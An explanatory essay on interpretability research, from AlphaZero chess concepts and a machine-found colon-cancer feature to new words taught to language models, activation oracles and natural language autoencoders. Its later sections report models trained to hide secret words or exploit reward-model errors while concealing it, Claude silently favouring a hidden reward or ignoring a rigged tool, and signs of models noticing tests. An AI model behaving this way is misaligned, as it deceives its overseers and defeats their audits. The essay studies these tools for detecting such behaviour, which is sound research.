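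In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but a queen sacrifice for a slow, long-term advantage is rare. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves for the concept behind this puzzle in the first phase and two out of four in the last. Another player's comments on a different concept suggested understanding, but the player answered correctly before the lesson and incorrectly after it.

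Players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is too small, because any 13 whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice this minimum, but a test that counts only the direction of change, eight up and two down, gives a p-value of 0.11.

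More seriously, the study had no control group. The puzzles in the last phase may have been easier, although the researchers assigned them at random. The players may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, and Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with their student networks, but not with people. The results show that top players can move closer to AlphaZero's choices after a short lesson, but they don't establish that the players learned the particular concepts the vectors represent. Nobody had a word for any of those concepts afterward. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

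### Tumour cells beside fat

In medicine, a feature found by a machine did acquire a name. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease, without telling it what to look for. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not, the network gave the first a higher risk about 70% of the time.

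The researchers then tested how much of the variation in the model's scores existing medical vocabulary could explain. Nine standard features, including the tumour's stage and grade and the patient's age, explained only 18%. The researchers then used a separate network, which judges how similar two images are, to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of the groups explained about 60%.

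Three pathologists described sample patches from those ten groups. They described one group partly as out-of-focus regions, which reflect the scan rather than the cancer. The group with the highest risk score contained small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and Wulczyn and colleagues named it the "tumor adipose feature". The network gave these patches an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. The amount of this feature alone predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did.

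The feature predicted survival even among patients whose tumours had reached the same depth category, which suggests that the network was not only detecting how deeply the tumour had grown. Depth was a possible explanation because a tumour that has grown through the bowel wall often reaches fat. The evidence that the network relied on the feature is strong but indirect, because the researchers did not alter the fat in an image and measure the change in score.

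People learned the feature easily. Three people who were not pathologists identified it in 90.0% to 95.5% of 200 patches, and two pathologists did so in 87.0% and 90.5%. Two pathologists later scored slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scores were reproducible and separated patients by risk. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new features for predicting survival from machine learning. Unlike the chess study, the colon cancer study tested what people had learned against an outcome that did not depend on the machine's output.

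However, other pathologists had noticed much the same feature without a network. They had been studying direct contact between tumour and fat cells, and published their own marker, SARIFA, in the same year. In colorectal cancer, a slide is positive for SARIFA if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes SARIFA and the network's feature as "very similar but not identical". *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* treats the two discoveries as independent support for the same underlying biology.

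That agreement makes the finding more credible, but doctors have not yet tested it prospectively. All the studies in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, used past cases.

The tumour feature resembles the bank's relay accounts. Pathologists already had words for tumour cells, fat and contact, but did not know that this combination mattered. The chess concepts are harder cases, because the researchers who found them warn that their own descriptions may miss something.

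### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for such concepts. They give three reasons besides brevity.

First, language tends to settle on a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" is often too vague. The words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll", fall between the two. Listing every calculation in a network gives too much detail, like the word for the chairs, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is closer to the vagueness of "thing".

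Second, a new word guards against confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name may lead people to assume that the neuron responds to sentiment as they understand it. A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, reminds them that the machine's concept may differ from theirs.

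Third, people can combine a new word with words they already know. Someone who has learned a word for a model's concept of a good answer can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short. A concept vector can also steer a model, but people cannot use it in a sentence.

One opposing view is that scale will solve the problem. Language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poetry and working code, so the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown, and larger models might eventually close the gap. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways people cannot make sense of, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap because they will, by definition, do things people do not know how to do.

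This last step treats a gap in ability as a gap in concepts, but superhuman ability can also come from raw computing power, as Schut and colleagues point out. Probes of AlphaZero provide measurements, which are more useful here than definitions. For threats and material, the match with human concepts improved during training and then declined, which does not fit steady convergence. However, many other concepts remained readable, and a linear probe can stop detecting a concept that the network has begun to store differently. AlphaZero also trained without human games, while language models learn mostly from human writing. The chess results therefore count against convergence as a general law, but they do not settle what happens to language models as they grow.

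Another objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but point out that anyone who had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats. The tumour feature supports both sides, because doctors can explain it in one sentence of ordinary medical language but gave it a short name anyway.

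### Teaching a model a new word

A language model turns every word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w to the vocabulary and give it an embedding E_w, copied from an existing word or filled with random numbers. They then write prompts that contain the new word, such as a request for a recipe followed by "Give me a w answer". Each prompt comes with a chosen response, which shows the concept, and a rejected one, which does not. Training looks for

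the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and L a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the chosen response. Every other number in the model stays frozen. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word, a guarantee that ordinary retraining cannot offer.

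The first experiments used Gemma, a family of open models from Google. One new word helped Gemma keep to a requested length. When test prompts asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never produced an answer of the right length without the word, but often did with it. Another word stood for variety, which the researchers tested by asking Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The word made its guesses much more varied.

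These two words carry human concepts to the machine, and only the third experiment worked in the other direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, although training had never combined the word with "not". Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is modest, and people learn from the experiment that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, which existing words can already express.

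### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a model what its new words meant. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, with 2,100 examples per word.

The model had seen only examples of each concept in use, never a definition, yet it could often produce a relevant description. For the word that stood for wrong answers, it wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A description like this could be a lucky guess or an invention, so the researchers checked it by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

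(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. A prompt that lowered the average to 22 would therefore score about 50%. To get the long descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms.

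| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that ordinary language is enough. The main exception was the habit of saying "like", where the description recovered only a third of the effect. But all seven concepts already had plain English names, so a good English description was bound to exist. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a model can find such a description, but it provides little evidence about whether every machine concept has one.

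Plug-in evaluation also measures behaviour rather than meaning. The description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, higher than the word itself, partly because it included instructions to output random words or strings of characters. Following those instructions produces wrong answers, but it is different from answering a question incorrectly. Like a high-fidelity surrogate, a description can produce the right outputs and still misdescribe what the word does.

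When asked for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". A request for "a lack answer" would make no sense to an English speaker, but it cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The shared association may mean that models are becoming more like one another without becoming more like us, but Google built both of these models, and they may have learned from similar data.

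Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect where a word's embedding started more than what it had learned. Four of the words, including the one for "like", started training from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself, and none had much effect. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Repeating the training from a different starting word would show how many of the synonyms stay the same.

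A final experiment used one concept that has no everyday name, namely an answer that is more probable under a stronger Gemini model than a reference answer is. The researchers trained a word for this concept together with words for short answers and answers with many numbers. The alternative was to put five examples of the desired kind of answer in the prompt.

Examples worked better than new words for the familiar concepts. They produced short answers 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the new word. For the unfamiliar concept, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and examples only 28%. New words also worked better when a request combined all three concepts, with an overall score of 0.48 compared with 0.39 for examples. With the new word, a user could ask for answers to which Gemini would assign a high probability, and combine that request with others in a sentence, without knowing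 what those answers have in common.

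## Describing activations in sentences, from 2024

Gemma could often describe, in ordinary sentences, a new word it had learned only from examples. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in a similar way. Earlier methods mostly choose from a fixed list, such as the concepts in Broden, the named positions of a concept bottleneck or the features of a sparse autoencoder, so they cannot express a pattern missing from the list. Sentences can express such a pattern because they combine familiar words to describe things nobody has named, such as the bank's relay accounts before they had a name. But because the model can write anything, its description can include claims that have no basis in the activation.

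### Readers trained on questions with known answers

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, gets text out of an activation without additional training. It copies the activation into a second run of a language model, under a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. But the model has not been trained to read activations inserted this way. LatentQA, from the same year, adds that training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers train a model to read activations using triplets of an activation, a question and an answer.

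To make a triplet, they give the target model an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. The reader then answers questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. The instruction determines the right answer, so nobody has to decode the activations to check the reader's answers. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

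Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied material. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples for that last task, since it needs no labels. An oracle's prompt contains placeholders, and at each one the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

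h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a consistent strength. Training an oracle for a model of 8 billion parameters on about a million examples took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one set, called Taboo, each model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never states it. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though they had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models and the word appeared nowhere in the text. On models that follow hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles also matched or beat the best method that does not look inside the model. That method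 has the model complete a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

Reading a fact from an activation is less impressive if the fact can be inferred from the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) reused questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. They gave the activations to a LatentQA reader and only the text to an ordinary copy of the same model. With Meta's Llama 3.1, both were right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral, an open model from Mistral, the reader scored 61% and the copy 68%. Patchscopes scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral.

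Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the LatentQA reader in most categories. When they gave the reader knowledge that the target model lacked, the reader tended to use that knowledge in its answers. A reader's answer can therefore be factually correct but wrong about the target model. This criticism does not apply to the Taboo result, because neither the text nor the oracle's training contained the link between a model and its secret word.

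### Training on reconstruction instead of answers

Supervised readers can be trained only on activations whose contents are already known. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't have this limit, because each description is scored on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

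An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description but not the original text, and outputs an activation.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on inputs that have a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the target's activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries are one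 model's guesses about what another might be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The main training then minimises the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is a description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts this loss on a more readable scale:

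FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the error were 0.50 for always returning h̄ and 0.15 for the NLA, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

The reconstructor has a known target, so ordinary training moves its output towards h. The verbalizer has no correct text to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6) and another leads to (0, 1), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to generate descriptions like the first.

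The loss does not require the description to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A KL penalty counters this by discouraging the verbalizer from moving away from the word choices it made after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

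The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 processors. The finished NLA generates up to 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

### A language switch, a rigged tool and a rhyme

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers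 to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the reported number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret these mentions as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive.

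The rhyme experiment went further by editing a description. Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

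Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then scaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the strength was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. Some lines were garbled, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

Because the edited text contained "mouse", adding Δ might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by editing a word that doesn't name a possible answer. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference at a single token, made odd answers more common than adding a random vector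 did. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

### How often the descriptions are wrong, and where

The description of the carrot couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model pick out every claim about the input text and check it. They report that false claims occur at a "substantial rate" and that this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

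Claims in NLA descriptions are more often true when they concern the general subject than when they concern names or quotations, and false details tend to be close to the truth. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a plausible chronicle that the passage never mentioned. True claims are also more likely to recur in descriptions from neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for recurring themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once.

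They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim worsened it more on average than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify individual errors.

These checks all concern the input text, which anyone can read. Nobody can check descriptions of the model's plans or suspicions this way, and safety researchers want those descriptions most. Anthropic reports that in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, NLA texts referred to the model being tested, although the model never mentioned this in its output. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations.

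Those percentages depend on how they were measured. The researchers read the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description referred to a test. They do not interpret 26% as the model's degree of belief. In favour of the measure, it fell or stayed level when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they added or subtracted a vector associated with testing. However, in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. Even tokens next to an open mention often had descriptions that did not refer to a test.

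One auditing exercise tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. The model's odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents with an NLA identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while agents with other tools did so in less than 3%. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward model behind them.

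### Recovering the passage instead of reading the activation

An NLA could also get a good score by working out the original passage and quoting it. An activation reflects the text that led to it, so the quotation would help the reconstructor, but a reader who has the transcript would learn nothing new from it. The descriptions are too short to quote long passages in full, but even a short quotation can help a lot. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for finished NLAs.

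Recovering the passage cannot by itself explain every result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, unchanged, to twelve models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. The descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the models never output it.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used activations that came from no passage at all. They took the activations for three words and combined them by arithmetic, as in

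king − man + woman

which should point towards "queen". Across four open models and about 30,000 such analogies, a single description contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own positions. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Perhaps the verbalizer simply drifted from "woman" to "queen", so they also looked at analogies in which the third word alone never led to the expected one. The rate was still 77% to 82%.

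They then subtracted an original model's activation from its secret-keeping copy's activation. For most of the copies, describing the difference revealed the secret word, even at positions before the user's message began. This is strong evidence that NLA descriptions do more than summarize the input. But the experiments tested only single words, so they don't show whether longer claims about what the model is doing are true.

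### Šekrst and Geld's objection

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction cannot settle that question, because a description needs only enough information to identify an activation and can provide it while misdescribing the activation's role. In their example, one clause of a description identifies a state as one that responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and a second clause explains its role as the model's decision to put bad news gently.

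If the reconstructor needs only the first clause, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second clause with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A false explanation that produced the same reconstruction would score as well as the true one. Changing the state and watching the output could tell them apart, because only the true explanation predicts that the model will become blunter or gentler.

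Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion test in the same way. They argue that if the score measured truth, it would treat all false claims alike. Related false claims matter more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness. The deletion test also covered only claims about the input text, so it included no explanatory clauses.

The editing experiments are the best evidence against Šekrst and Geld. If a description of a reward for even numbers had nothing to do with the model's choice, changing the reward to a penalty in that description should not have produced more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the reconstruction score. In their view, the edited word leads the reconstructor to produce a vector in another region of activation space, and the model's behaviour, not the score, shows what that region does.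 They add that the model may have responded to the vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The model's internal state affects its choice, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. The editing experiments run the test they want, which is to change the model and observe what it does, but confirming two descriptions does not show that the thousands of untested ones are correct. Even in the rhyme case the support is incomplete, because adding a vector shows that the model can be pushed towards "mouse", not that it was relying on the described plan. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text is closer to an interchange intervention. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where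 earlier work had located the planning.

Šekrst and Geld overstate their objection when they call the score "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part of a description, since they grant elsewhere that explanatory words can raise the score by changing the reconstruction. An activation may also store a plan, in which case describing the plan helps identify the activation. For example, "The line will end in rabbit" both identifies the state and describes what it is for. Reconstruction gives some support to such claims, but very little to claims about why the model formed the plan.

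Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld's practical advice fits well with this and would make the check routine. An auditor edits the explanatory clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the output stays the same, the clause has no support and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it changes, the auditor adds the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to keep identifying and explanatory claims in separate fields, and they want more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences.

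Such a check is hardest in the case where it matters most, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because there is no independent record of that suspicion. Any other difference between tests and real use, such as the formatting of benchmark questions, could have moved the NLA measure in the same direction as suspicion would.

### Information the model could not report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where an activation contains information the model does not give when asked. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and three facts about who wrote a text or when: a blogger's age group, the period between 1700 and 1920 when a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. All three could help a model predict the next word, but its training as an assistant gives it little practice in stating them. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away.

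Qwen3-8B answered questions about each property in 32 wordings. In one condition it read the text, and in the other it read only NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Since the same model answered in both conditions, the descriptions must have provided usable information that it did not extract from the text. Part of the gain may come from the warm start, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the summaries that taught the verbalizer what to mention. The gain also depends on the model being weak. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either source.

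Bazzani and Mossing then tried to improve the NLA. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted mixture of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 steps of training, a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. This substantially reduced false claims but made the NLA less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

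Rewarding accuracy from the beginning worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, when a text announced an event held by a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at two named American universities. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

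All the evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts but got worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor leave less room for details that would help an auditor. This is a problem for the method, because the score that guides training can rise while the descriptions become less useful.

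Another evaluation did not improve after the first 100 steps. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model chose that wrong option, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark was responsible. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the mark. None of their changes to the NLA clearly helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

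### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of prediction on a large scale, using behaviour that arose naturally rather than secrets researchers had planted. An AI agent searched a model's replies for something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), taking "max" for the highest number it could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

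Each experiment yields a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. A strong language model then read the transcript and estimated how probable each claim was. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. For Gemma 3, with 1,294 claims, the results were:

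| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and with more consultations or more positions per consultation.

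The tools did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one failure, Gemma had filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the descriptions, it had noticed that the name appeared only in that default.

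The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they rarely said that one caused the other. A judge model found an explicit statement of this for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld warn of descriptions that contain a false explanation, whereas these mostly contained no explanation to check.

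Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to generate hypotheses. They described four of the behaviours from the original NLA study to older Claude models, including the language switch and the rigged tool, without giving the causes. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. They wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the guessing easier, and an auditor would still have to decide which guess to pursue. Even so, the result weakens the case studies as evidence that an NLA can discover causes that a capable model would not have suggested.

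These results are compatible with Bazzani and Mossing's because the tests require different information. A single activation can encode an author's native language. But whether renaming an input would prevent a mistake depends on how the model would process another prompt, which the activation from the original prompt may not encode. The baselines also differ. Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with a small model's own reading of a text, while Karvonen and colleagues compared them with a reading by some of the strongest models available, which leaves much less for the descriptions to add.

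Planted secrets suit activation readers for a similar reason. A secret word is missing from the transcript, so it stands out in a description. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many other things the description might mention. The prediction test also excluded methods that change activations, since these come close to running the experiment itself, so its results are not evidence against editing a description and observing the result.

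If the bank used a language model to assess applications, an NLA might describe the transfers that mark a relay account, even though the loan officers have no word for them. That would give the bank a candidate for its missing concept. The description could appear even if the transfers did not affect the decision. The officers could check whether they did by removing the transfers from the application and running the model again.
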